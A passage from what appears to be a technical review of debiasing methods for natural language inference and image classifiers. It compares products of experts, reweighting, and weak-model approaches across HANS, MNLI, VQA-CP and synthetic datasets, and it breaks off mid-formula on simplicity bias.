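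The comparison also favors the debiased models, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the exponent on the bias-only probabilities over seven values, using each dataset's own development set in nearly every case. The ordinary model had no such setting. This kind of selection can raise accuracy even without debiasing. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) selected an ordinary BERT on each target's own development set instead of MNLI's, and accuracy rose by 1.0 point on SICK and 1.2 on SciTail. Most of the gains in the table are no larger than that, though those on SciTail and SPR are. For the GLUE diagnostic set, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned on MNLI instead, so its gain of 0.6 points is the least affected by this advantage of the ten, but it is small and reported without a measure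 of variation between runs.

The effects were larger but less consistent with the older InferSent model. Product of experts raised its accuracy by 9.2 points on SPR and 4.6 on QQP, but lowered it by 1.1 on SciTail, where BERT had gained the most. InferSent also had a second setting to tune for each dataset, which allowed up to 35 combinations.

The benefit disappeared in the one comparable study that did not tune on the target dataset. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and selected their models on MNLI's development data. Using a product of experts with a hypothesis-only model lowered the average score on four general-purpose datasets, including SICK and SciTail, from 58.0 to 56.7. This does not directly contradict the SNLI results, because the training set differs, but it suggests that the transfer gains depend on knowing something about the target dataset.

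Even a clean gain in this experiment would be limited evidence, because the bias is the same throughout. It would show that ignoring hypothesis cues helps on data where those cues are useless, but not how the model handles other biases.

A gain may not even carry over to a second test of the same bias. He and colleagues used two stress tests that add phrases such as "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to MNLI pairs. The phrases lower the word overlap or introduce a negation word without changing the correct label. An ordinary BERT's F1 score on entailments was only 19.2 on the overlap test and 2.4 on the negation test. Debiasing with the hand-built features, which cover both overlap and negation and worked well on HANS, changed these scores to 15.0 and 4.3. Debiasing with the hypothesis-only model did somewhat better, with 27.5 and 7.3. He and colleagues suspect that the added phrases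 also cause errors unrelated to overlap or negation, since even their hand-built bias-only model did not do much worse than usual on these tests.

### Does removing hypothesis cues help on HANS?

A hypothesis-only model has no information about word overlap between premise and hypothesis. If training another model to avoid its predictions improves results on HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, the benefit has spread from one bias to another. He and colleagues report large gains on HANS, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues saw a small drop and conclude that models debiased against hypothesis cues do not generalize to it.

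The studies use different measures. He et al. report an F1 score for each label, but HANS has equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments, so the two scores determine the accuracy. The table shows all results as percent accuracy for BERT trained on MNLI, and adds two other studies.

| Study | Ordinary | Product with a hypothesis-only model | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 ± 1.9 | 60.4 | Four for the ordinary model, no spread given for the product |
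| Liu and colleagues | 63.8 | 63.8 | Median of three |
| Puli and colleagues | 63.6 | 64.5 | Average of four |
| He and colleagues | about 52 | about 67 | No spread given |

Three of the four studies found a change of 1.5 points or less. The larger change in the fourth came mostly from pairs that test plain word overlap, where the F1 score on non-entailments rose from 7.8 to 79.8. The score rose from 0.4 to 23.7 on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 11.9 to 40.8 on pairs where it is a grammatical unit of the premise. The debiased model still got at least 96% of the entailments right in each group, so the gains did not come simply from answering "non-entailment" more often.

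The size of this gain depends heavily on the ordinary BERT's low starting point. Its F1 score of 7.8 means that it got only about 4% of the plain-overlap non-entailments right. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained ordinary BERT with five random seeds and found an average of 38.9% on the same kind of pairs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. Given that spread, 4% is unusually low, and the debiased model's 69% is high but possible for an ordinary run. Chance alone probably did not produce the 65-point gap, but it could account for a good part of it. The other two bias-only models in the study produced similar jumps, but these add less evidence than independent comparisons would, because He and colleagues compared all three with the same ordinary model.

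The low starting score may come from the training set-up rather than bad luck. The ordinary BERT in *UNMASK* averaged 52.4% on HANS over three seeds, so some set-ups may reliably produce a weaker baseline, which leaves more room to improve.

Training length also differs. He and colleagues trained the debiased BERT for twice as long as the ordinary one, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both for three epochs. Training the ordinary BERT for equally long would have shown how much the extra epochs contributed. The strength of the bias-only model is a less likely explanation. Both He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained a full-sized language model on the hypotheses and froze it. Liu and colleagues' model was more accurate (60.4% against 52.5%, on different halves of the MNLI development data), yet debiasing with it had no effect on HANS results.

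Results for the other two main models that He and colleagues tested support the same conclusion. With the hypothesis-only model, F1 on plain-overlap non-entailments rose from 0.5 to 1.7 for Decomposable Attention and from 3.2 to 10.5 for ESIM, so the 72-point jump is specific to BERT in that study. The results suggest that removing hypothesis cues does little or nothing to reduce a model's reliance on overlap.

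### Targeting several known biases at once

If removing one bias does not remove the others, the next step is to target each of them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got good results this way with two biases. The table gives the percent accuracy of BERT trained with a product of experts. The first two columns are for MNLI's mismatched development set and its hard subset.

| Bias-only models | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
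|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 ± 1.9 |
| Hypothesis-only | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Overlap and sentence structure | 84.6 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 66.3 ± 0.6 |
| Both | 84.4 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 68.0 ± 1.2 |

Training with one bias-only model helps mainly on the test that targets its bias. BERT trained with both bias-only models keeps most of the gain on MNLI hard and all of the gain on HANS, and its in-distribution performance barely drops.

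Liu and colleagues targeted three biases and had more trouble. They used an overlap model, a hypothesis-only model, and a model given only the lengths of the two sentences. Their test sets include about 370 MNLI pairs in which the words of the hypothesis point to the wrong label, and a stress test in which the two sentences differ greatly in length. "General" is the average for the four general-purpose datasets.

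| Test | Ordinary | Overlap | Hypothesis-only | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.5 |
| SNLI hard | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| Misleading hypothesis words | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Length stress test | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 79.9 |
| General | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

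The overlap model raised the HANS score by seven points but lowered every other score in the table. The largest drop, 3.8 points on misleading hypothesis words, is only about 14 pairs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no such loss on MNLI hard. The product of experts with the hypothesis-only model did not improve the score on either of the two tests meant for it, although reweighting with the same bias-only model raised both scores slightly.

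The product with all three bias-only models scored lower than ordinary BERT on every row, including HANS. The length model is a likely cause. Its accuracy was only 41.3%, about six points above always guessing the most common label, but using it alone lowered the score by 4.3 points on HANS and 2.6 on MNLI. It also overlaps with the hypothesis-only model, which has access to the hypothesis's length, so the product may count the same cue twice and over-correct for it.

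Liu and colleagues got their best results by using reweighting to debias three separate models, one for each bias, and combining the models' predictions at test time. This scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, and matched or beat ordinary BERT on every row of the table. However, it requires running three models, and combining several models often improves accuracy even without debiasing. They did not compare it with a combination of three ordinary BERTs.

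### Planting a hidden bias

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested what happens to a bias that goes untargeted because nobody has noticed it. For *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, they built six datasets with two planted biases each, then debiased BERT against one bias in each dataset and left the other alone.

All six tasks ask for a yes-or-no judgment about a pair of texts. Three use sequences of ten numbers, so that nothing BERT learned about language in pretraining can interfere:

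- **Greater number:** Is the first number of sequence 1 larger than that of sequence 2?
- **Sum:** Is the sum of the first five numbers larger in sequence 1?
- **Factorization:** Is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use English sentences. In lexical inference, the model judges whether two sentences that differ in one word, such as "sickness" and "illness", mean the same thing. In logical inference, it gets a list of people walking down a street and judges whether a statement with many "and"s and "or"s is true of them. Commonsense inference uses the DPR pronoun data, where the model has to work out, for example, who "he" is in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders".

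The targeted bias is always a single word or symbol that signals the label. In lexical inference, the sentences normally begin "What the group hate most". Replacing "hate" with "like" signals entailment, and replacing it with "love" signals non-entailment. The hidden bias depends on whether the two texts match. In some pairs, each sentence starts with "What we believe" or "What we think", and the label is entailment if the openings match and non-entailment if they differ. The two biases are independent of each other and of the real answer to the task, and some examples contain neither.

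Ravichander and colleagues supplied the probabilities that a model relying on the targeted bias would give, and 0.5 wherever that bias was absent, instead of training a bias-only model. The debiasing therefore used close to ideal information about the targeted bias.

They then measured how often the trained model's answer agreed with the label that each bias signals. A value of 0.5 means the bias has no influence, and 1 means it fully determines the answer. The table compares results for ordinary training and the product of experts, averaged over five seeds. The last column is accuracy in percent on test pairs with neither bias.

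| Task | Targeted bias, ordinary → product | Hidden bias, ordinary → product | Unbiased accuracy, ordinary → product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Sum | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0 → 80.8 |
| Factorization | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9 → 50.0 |
| Lexical inference | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 70.1 |
| Logical inference | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0 → 93.8 |
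| Commonsense inference | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 50.6 |

The product of experts removed the influence of the targeted bias on all six tasks, so a test set built around that bias would have shown a large improvement. But the influence of the hidden bias rose on every task, and on three of them it came to determine nearly every answer. Accuracy on unbiased pairs improved noticeably only on lexical inference, by 2.5 points, and fell by six points on logical inference.

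BERT switched most completely from the targeted bias to the hidden one on tasks it could not do. On factorization and commonsense inference, it was guessing both before and after debiasing, so once the targeted bias was gone, only the hidden bias was left to learn. On tasks it could do well, such as identifying the greater number, its reliance on the hidden bias increased little.

Reweighting behaved much like product of experts, but switched more on the sum task (0.90) and logical inference (0.90). Confidence regularization switched least (0.56 to 0.83), but this may not be an advantage, because it also left more of the targeted bias in place on several tasks, and its accuracy on the greater-number task fell from 94.5% to 85.5%. It trains the model to make less confident predictions on biased examples, which discourages learning any pattern that would predict their labels, including the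 correct one.

The theory from the earlier sections doesn't rule this behavior out, because the ideal main model divides out only what the bias-only model predicts. In these datasets the real task feature completely determines the label, so a model with unlimited data and ability would need neither bias. But a real model learns whichever remaining patterns are easiest, and nothing in the product separates a hidden bias from the task.

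Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the hidden bias removed from the data, leaving the targeted bias as the only shortcut. The product again eliminated the targeted bias's influence. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.2% on the greater-number task but fell from 85.3% to 69.8% on the sum task. On factorization and commonsense inference, it stayed close to 50%, at 50.2% and 52.8%.

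BERT seems unable to learn factorization. The researchers measured the difficulty of each task by how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the inputs and a model that learns along the way. The roughly 16,400 factorization labels took 16,426 bits, about one bit per label, which means the model had found no pattern. The greater-number labels took 3,877 bits. Debiasing can stop a model from using a shortcut, but a model that can't learn the task then has no other way to predict the labels.

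On the lexical inference data, models trained with the product or reweighting got better at ignoring the targeted bias as the amount of training data increased. With more wrong labels, these models relied more on the hidden bias, while ordinarily trained models relied more on the targeted one. This is a practical concern because most real datasets contain some wrong labels.

The larger and newer DeBERTa-large behaved much like BERT on the three language tasks. The study's main limits are that its data is artificial and that it covers only two biases. Its datasets are also small, with 2,080 to 20,000 training examples compared with MNLI's 393,000, and the hidden bias is unusually clean. Real datasets probably contain many weaker patterns that may compete with one another. The study therefore shows that a complete switch can happen while a model scores perfectly on the targeted test, but not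 how often this happens in practice. The effects were smaller on real NLI data, where debiasing against one bias mostly raised or lowered performance on tests of other biases by a few points.

### Why a hidden bias can gain influence

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same problem in images. On ImageNet and on a new dataset called UrbanCars, reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. UrbanCars has 8,000 training images, and the task is to classify the car in each image as one of two types. Both the background and another object in the image are associated with the type of car. Li and colleagues labeled the car, background and other object in every image, so they could see which shortcut a model was using.

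*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for part of the effect. It studies a linear classifier that adds up evidence from the real signal and several shortcuts, all independent given the label. The classifier weights each source by its log-odds of being right in the training data, and it is right when the total for the correct label is above zero.

Suppose the real signal contributes 1.5 toward the correct label, the background contributes 1, and the other object contributes 2. On images where a shortcut is misleading, its contribution is negative. The table shows what happens when training removes the background's contribution from the sum.

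| Type of image | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts helpful | 4.5, right | 3.5, right |
| Only the background misleading | 2.5, right | 3.5, right |
| Only the object misleading | 0.5, right | −0.5, wrong |
| Both misleading | −1.5, wrong | −0.5, wrong |

The classifier now fails on images with a misleading object, which it used to get right. Its weight on the object hasn't changed, but the background no longer adds to the real signal, which is too weak to outweigh the object alone. Still, the worst total across the four types has improved from −1.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst type never falls as more shortcuts are removed from this classifier. They don't all have to be removed, because the classifier gets every type right once the real signal outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

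Alavi's method removes shortcuts by editing images, for instance by replacing their backgrounds, rather than by combining models. But in this simple setting, a product of experts has the same solution. An accurate bias-only model for the background supplies exactly the background's log-odds, so the ideal main model gives the background zero weight and leaves the other weights unchanged.

This is a useful way to interpret the results of Ravichander and colleagues. In an ordinary BERT, the targeted bias often outweighs the hidden one. When it no longer does, answers can agree with the hidden bias more often even if BERT is no more sensitive to it than before. The rule also fits the differences between their tasks. The hidden bias came to dominate the answers where BERT had learned nothing else that could outweigh it, but its influence grew little on the greater-number task, where BERT had learned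 the real signal well.

In Alavi's simulations of the linear classifier, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases, and it changed in the same directions in deep networks trained on images. When only half of the training inputs were edited, the classifier kept some weight on the removed shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Milder debiasing may therefore cause fewer side effects, though it removes less of the bias.

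The theory assumes that shortcuts are independent and that their contributions add up, but real shortcuts may interact. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, found that mixing strong and weak shortcuts could produce intermediate results, and leaves the effect of such interactions for further study.

### Seven biases in one image

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) contains the most demanding test of hidden biases in images. Its Biased MNIST dataset places a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties are associated with the digit: its color, its position, the background color, the shapes in the other cells and their color, and the type and color of a texture. In a training image, each property has a 70% chance of taking the value paired with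 the digit and otherwise takes a random other value. In the test data, the properties are unrelated to the digit.

They compared ordinary training with seven methods. Only one of these, RUBi, is an ensemble of a main model and a bias-only model. The other six reweight groups of examples, optimize for the worst group, penalize the network's internal features or outputs, or reweight examples using a second network that is given no information about the bias. The researchers describe the product of experts and the learned-mixin but did not test them here because RUBi had done better in preliminary tests. RUBi is not a product of experts, so its results are only indirect evidence about that method.

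RUBi's bias-only branch received the biased property itself, such as the digit's color. The table gives accuracy in percent. For Biased MNIST and CelebA, this is the average accuracy across groups of examples that share the same label and biased properties. For GQA, it is the average of the accuracies on common and rare answers. The Biased MNIST and GQA figures are also averaged over different choices of the targeted property.

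| Training method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| RUBi | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Reweighting by group | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |

RUBi gained seven points on CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair and the known bias is gender. CelebA has only four groups and one known bias, so it tests the targeted bias. On the other two datasets, RUBi did worse than ordinary training. The CelebA and GQA figures come from single runs, but the loss on GQA is large and consistent with the results on rare answers in the previous section.

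Shrestha and colleagues looked for the source of the failures by measuring, for each property of Biased MNIST, the gap in accuracy between images that follow the pattern and images that break it. When RUBi targeted a property, the gap for that property was small, but the gaps for the other six stayed large. The same was true of reweighting by group and optimizing for the worst group.

RUBi's accuracy fell as the researchers increased the number of targeted properties from one to all seven, and it was below that of ordinary training throughout. This may be because a bias-only branch that knows all seven properties can predict almost every training label, which leaves the main model little to learn from. Picking the digit that most of the seven properties point to would be right about 98% of the time, and only about two images in 10,000 break all seven patterns.

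The digit's position barely affected any of the models. Standard convolutional networks are bad at using absolute position. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the gap for position grew from 2–9 points to 11–26 points. Whether an untargeted pattern does harm therefore depends partly on the architecture, and a list of biases made for one model may not suit a more capable one.

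### Biases that remain in the representations

All the evidence so far concerns a model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov examined the model's internal representations and found that debiasing often made the targeted bias easier to detect in them.

They used a probe, a small classifier trained on another model's internal representations. They kept the trained BERT fixed and trained a linear probe on the list of numbers it computes for a sentence pair just before its final layer. The probe learned to predict whether the pair has a biased feature, e.g. whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They scored the probe by compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers without the probe, divided by the number needed when using the probe as it learns. A higher value means the feature is easier to extract.

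The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent with ordinary training and with a product of experts, averaged over five seeds. The bias-only model uses overlap features for MNLI and SNLI, and the claim alone for FEVER. Accuracy is measured on the matching type of non-entailment pairs in HANS or on FEVER symmetric.

| Training data and feature | Compression, ordinary | Compression, product | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, product |
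|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, word overlap | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| MNLI, unbroken stretch | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 6.5 ± 3.0 | 17.4 ± 1.8 |
| SNLI, word overlap | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 6.3 | 65.0 ± 10.9 |
| FEVER, negation words | 2.97 ± 0.10 | 3.00 ± 0.05 | 56.0 ± 2.0 | 61.9 ± 1.6 |

On MNLI, the debiased model relied less on overlap in its answers, but overlap was easier to extract from its representations. On SNLI and FEVER, the differences for this version of product of experts are too small to mean much, though some other methods showed clearer increases. Across methods, the bias was usually easier to extract from models that had improved more on the out-of-distribution test. The correlation was positive for six of the seven combinations of feature and dataset, but each correlation was based on only six to eight models. Mendelson and Belinkov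 also varied the strength of a single method, the debiased focal loss, and found that stronger debiasing made overlap easier to extract from models trained on MNLI.

A probe may detect a feature that the model does not use. The probe learns its own weights, and BERT's final layer may ignore the same information or combine it with something else. On MNLI, some models encoded more information about negation words, but their accuracy on the hard subset did not change. Ravichander and colleagues measured answers instead of representations for this reason.

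Representing the feature is also useful to a debiased model. To recognize that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", a model has to detect that the words are the same and then process how they are arranged. The main model may instead have over-corrected, using overlap as evidence against entailment. That would also require detecting overlap, and the probe can't distinguish between the two cases.

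Mendelson and Belinkov also checked whether debiased models had learned more about language in general, which could explain their better scores on HANS. They probed for nine other properties, such as the tense of the main verb and whether the subject is singular or plural. Compression was slightly higher on average than for ordinary BERT, but the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. For tense, it was 2.52 ± 0.10 for the debiased models and 2.38 ± 0.12 for ordinary BERT. At least by this measure, debiasing changed how the model handled the targeted feature much more than it improved the model's general knowledge of grammar.

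## Weak models as a substitute for naming the bias

The methods so far mostly depend on someone suspecting a particular bias and building a model of it, so they cannot handle biases that nobody has noticed. One alternative is to assume that biases are the easiest patterns in a dataset to learn. A model too weak to learn the real task should then learn the biases and little else, and it can replace the bias-only model in the same product of experts.

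Using a weak model replaces a guess about one dataset with a general assumption about biases. Puli and colleagues proved that training data alone cannot show which patterns are unreliable, and that limit still applies. As *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out, some assumption is necessary when nothing is known about the bias, and a common one is that biased features are easy to learn or learned early in training.

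### Few examples or few parameters

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) first tested the assumption on a planted bias. They added a label code to 30% of MNLI's training hypotheses and made it correct in 60% to 90% of those. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly every test pair with a correct code and wrong on nearly every pair with an incorrect one.

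A model stopped that early has learned the bias, but it is too unsure of its answers to be much use in a product of experts. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its answers a probability of about 0.4. A BERT trained for three epochs on 2,000 examples was confident. Utama and colleagues froze this second model and used its predictions on the rest of the training data to debias a fresh BERT.

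They set the degree of weakness without out-of-distribution data. They looked for a number of examples and epochs at which the weak model correctly answered 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen, and assigned a probability above 0.9 to over 90% of its answers. An easier task needs a weaker model, so they used only 500 examples for QQP. The result also depends on which examples the weak model is trained on. Of ten weak models trained on different random samples of MNLI, one never did better than guessing, though such a failure is easy to spot.

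Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the weak model instead. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with the main model's 110 million, and trained it on the full dataset. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS it classified 99.8% of the entailments correctly but only 0.4% of the non-entailments, so it had learned the overlap rule almost perfectly.

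They also read 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. In 43% of them it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for two sentences that shared at least five words. Nobody had specified either bias for training. They were mainly checking for biases known from earlier work, but they noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" also seemed to lead to predictions of contradiction.

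The results depended heavily on the weak model's size. With a weak model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the HANS non-entailments right but only 3% of the entailments, and its accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, which is worse than guessing. The weak model had presumably learned so much of the task that the main model was trained to avoid correct answers. Sanh and colleagues compared sizes on MNLI and HANS and used the smallest model they tested, but they give no rule for choosing a size from the training data alone.

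### Training a small and a large model together

Mixed Capacity Ensembles, the method in the 2020 paper by Clark and colleagues, trains the small and large models together because freezing the small model first had failed. It adds the small model's loss, with a weight of 0.2, to the combined loss. Either model could learn a simple pattern, but the added loss falls only if the small one learns it. This leaves the large model with the patterns that the small one cannot represent.

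A second mechanism pushes the two models toward the independence that the product formula assumes. For each batch, the method separately fits one simple classifier to the small model's features and another to the large model's, both to predict the label, and then combines their predictions. If both models represent the same cue, the combination counts it twice and becomes overconfident, so training favors removing the cue from one of them. Training takes about 1.3 to 2 times as long as usual.

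Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using out-of-distribution development sets, although the same value worked on all their datasets. Finding a suitable small model also took some trial and error. For MNLI they used a modified bag-of-words model, because the lower layers of BERT gave no improvement. On photos, a branch after the network's first block helped, but one after the third made performance worse. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) reports more success with the main model's shallow representations, so the failure with BERT's lower layers may be specific to Clark and colleagues' method.

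The method's results on VQA-CP came closest to those from naming the bias. With LXMERT as the main model, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4%, compared with 70.3% using a bias-only model built for the known bias. On the animal photos with misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, compared with 9.3 when the bias was named.

### Amplifying whatever is already easy

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) made a full-sized image network biased by changing its loss. They first studied when a bias does harm. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each digit was paired with a color, and 99% of the images had the matching color. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set where color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. But a network trained on the same images to name the color scored almost 100%, even though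 the digit predicted the color just as well. They call color a "malignant" bias in the first task and digit a "benign" bias in the second, and conclude that a bias does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task.

The two cases also looked different during training. With the malignant bias, the loss on images that fit the pattern quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions first rose and fell only later. With the benign bias, the two losses were almost the same throughout. To exploit this, Nam and colleagues train the biased network with generalized cross-entropy:

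loss = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

where *p* is the probability of the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by *p*^*q*. If *q* is 0.5, an example with a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence, and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps only 10%. The network therefore goes on learning what it already finds easy and mostly ignores the exceptions. The main text does not explain how they chose *q*.

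A second network trains alongside it, using reweighting rather than a product. The weight of each example is

*w* = *L*_B / (*L*_B + *L*_D)

where *L*_B and *L*_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks. The exceptions, which the biased network gets wrong, have weights close to 1. Accuracy on the colored digits rose from 50.3% to 74.0%. When the biased network used ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, so all the benefit depended on the amplifying loss. On CelebA, the method raised accuracy on hair color from 70.3% to 84.2% without using gender labels, close to the 85.4% of a method that did use them.

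Stopping training early is a simpler way to get a biased full-sized network. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a copy of the main model on CelebA for one epoch and treats its predictions as labels for the unknown bias. *Sebra* (2025) uses no separate model and ranks training examples by the order in which a network learns them, on the assumption that the easiest ones contain the most spurious features.

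Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, returned to text and the product of experts. They argue that the usual softmax over all labels makes a weak model less biased than it could be. On MNLI and FEVER, a classifier that only had to separate one label from the rest became confident more quickly on examples that fit a known bias and more slowly on the exceptions.

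Their method therefore trains one such classifier, or "bias expert", for each label. An ordinary TinyBERT first estimates how easy each example is. The expert for contradiction then gives more weight to easy contradictions and to hard examples of the other two labels, so that it learns the cues for contradiction and not those for entailment. A softmax over the experts' scores gives the probabilities for the product. Accuracy on HANS was 72.6% with both separate experts and weighting, 70.0% with separate experts alone, 68.5% with weighting alone and 67.9% with neither.

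The weighting strength was 0.2 on MNLI, 0.01 on FEVER and 0.3 on QQP. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most out-of-distribution test sets have no validation set for choosing such values, and they leave the problem of tuning them "without leaking information about the bias" to future work. In their comparison on HANS, accuracy began to fall once the strength exceeded 0.2, the value they used for MNLI.

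### Comparison with a named bias

Xiong and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison, changing the bias-only model while keeping the main model and the product of experts the same. Like Utama and colleagues, they used a BERT trained on 2,000 MNLI examples as the weak model. The table gives accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Bias-only model | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 61.2 ± 3.2 | 84.2 ± 0.2 |
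| Hand-built overlap features | 68.1 ± 3.4 | 82.8 ± 0.4 |
| Weak model | 69.0 ± 2.4 | 80.7 ± 0.2 |
| Weak model, temperature scaling | 69.9 ± 1.6 | 82.1 ± 0.2 |
| Weak model, Dirichlet calibration | 70.7 ± 1.0 | 82.3 ± 0.3 |

On HANS, the weak model did as well as the overlap features, which were designed for the bias that HANS tests. The 0.9-point difference is well within the variation between runs. But the weak model lowered the MNLI score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the overlap features.

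Much of the extra loss in MNLI accuracy came from the weak model's overconfidence, which follows from how Utama and colleagues choose that model. Calibration recovered about 1.5 points on MNLI and hardly changed the weak model's accuracy, so this result is better evidence for calibration than the earlier ones with the overlap model. It is not quite a fair test of the gains on HANS, because Xiong and colleagues selected models using HANS and took the calibrated ones from the second-to-last epoch.

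Utama and colleagues had reduced the drop in MNLI accuracy in a similar way. During training, they gradually lowered an exponent on the weak model's probabilities from 1 to 0.8, which makes the probabilities less extreme. This raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered it on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. When they lowered the exponent to zero in a reweighting experiment on QQP, the main model returned to its biased behavior, so it could still learn the shortcuts late in training.

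The next table compares the other results on HANS and MNLI. "Plus ordinary loss" means that the training loss was the loss on the product plus 0.3 times the main model's ordinary loss. Bias Experts also includes this term.

| Source | Weak model | HANS, ordinary → debiased | MNLI, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | BERT, 2,000 examples | 61.5 → 68.5 | 84.5 → 80.7 |
| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT | 62.4 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
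| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT, plus ordinary loss | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.5 → 83.3 |
| Clark and colleagues | Bag of words, trained jointly | 61.0 → 64.4 | 84.3 → 83.3 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Bias Experts | 62.4 → 72.6 | 84.5 → 82.7 |

The mixed-capacity method gains least on HANS, but Clark and colleagues did not tune it for that test. Bias Experts gains most, and its lead over the plain TinyBERT product is probably too large to be chance. However, Jeon and colleagues list the method of Ghaddar and colleagues at 71.2%, within 1.4 points of Bias Experts, and a gap that small on HANS means little.

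Using a weak model may also reduce accuracy on other datasets less than using a model of one bias. Utama and colleagues tested this with confidence regularization on four other NLI datasets, without tuning on them. Debiasing against overlap changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, whereas using the weak model improved it on all four datasets, by 3.0 points on one and by 0.4 to 0.5 points on the others.

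### When the easy pattern is a real signal

A model that scores 67% on a three-way task has probably learned more than biases. Utama and colleagues split MNLI's development set by whether an overlap model got each pair right. Their weak models scored 56% to 59% on the pairs the overlap model got wrong, far above chance. The weak models may have used other biases on those pairs, but they had probably also learned part of the task.

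Training in a product with a weak model can hurt performance. On SQuAD, the product with TinyBERT lowered F1 from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised it on AddSent by less than one point. Adding the ordinary loss raised F1 to 86.5 on SQuAD and 56.8 on AddSent. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak model had learned useful information that the main model should not lose entirely. On MNLI hard, the product scored 76.5%, slightly below the 77.0% of ordinary training, even though TinyBERT had clearly learned to rely on negation.

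Transfer was also mixed when they trained on SNLI. The product of experts gained over four points on SciTail and on SPR, but lost six on the GLUE diagnostic set and three on SNLI hard, even though they had tuned settings on each target's development data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had improved results on SNLI hard with a hypothesis-only model, so naming the bias worked better on this test.

In VQA, the question alone can legitimately narrow down the answer, as Niu and colleagues argued. Clark and colleagues therefore let their small model eliminate very unlikely answers at test time before the main model chooses among the rest. Without this step, accuracy on VQA-CP fell from 68.4% to 66.1%.

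Image methods have the same problem. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) notes that features meant to represent the bias also retain information about the class, because both come from the same feature space.

### When the unreliable pattern is hard to learn

The method can also fail in the opposite way, when a bias is too complex for the weak model to learn. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that biases may not be simple, but expect complex ones to matter less because models are less likely to learn them. Nam and colleagues' results support this, since they found that biases harder to learn than the intended task did little harm. Recent theory suggests that whether this holds depends on the amount of data.

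Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as if it were compressing the training labels. It has to describe its rule and then correct the rule's errors, so the total cost in bits is

cost = (length of the rule) + *N* × (extra bits per label)

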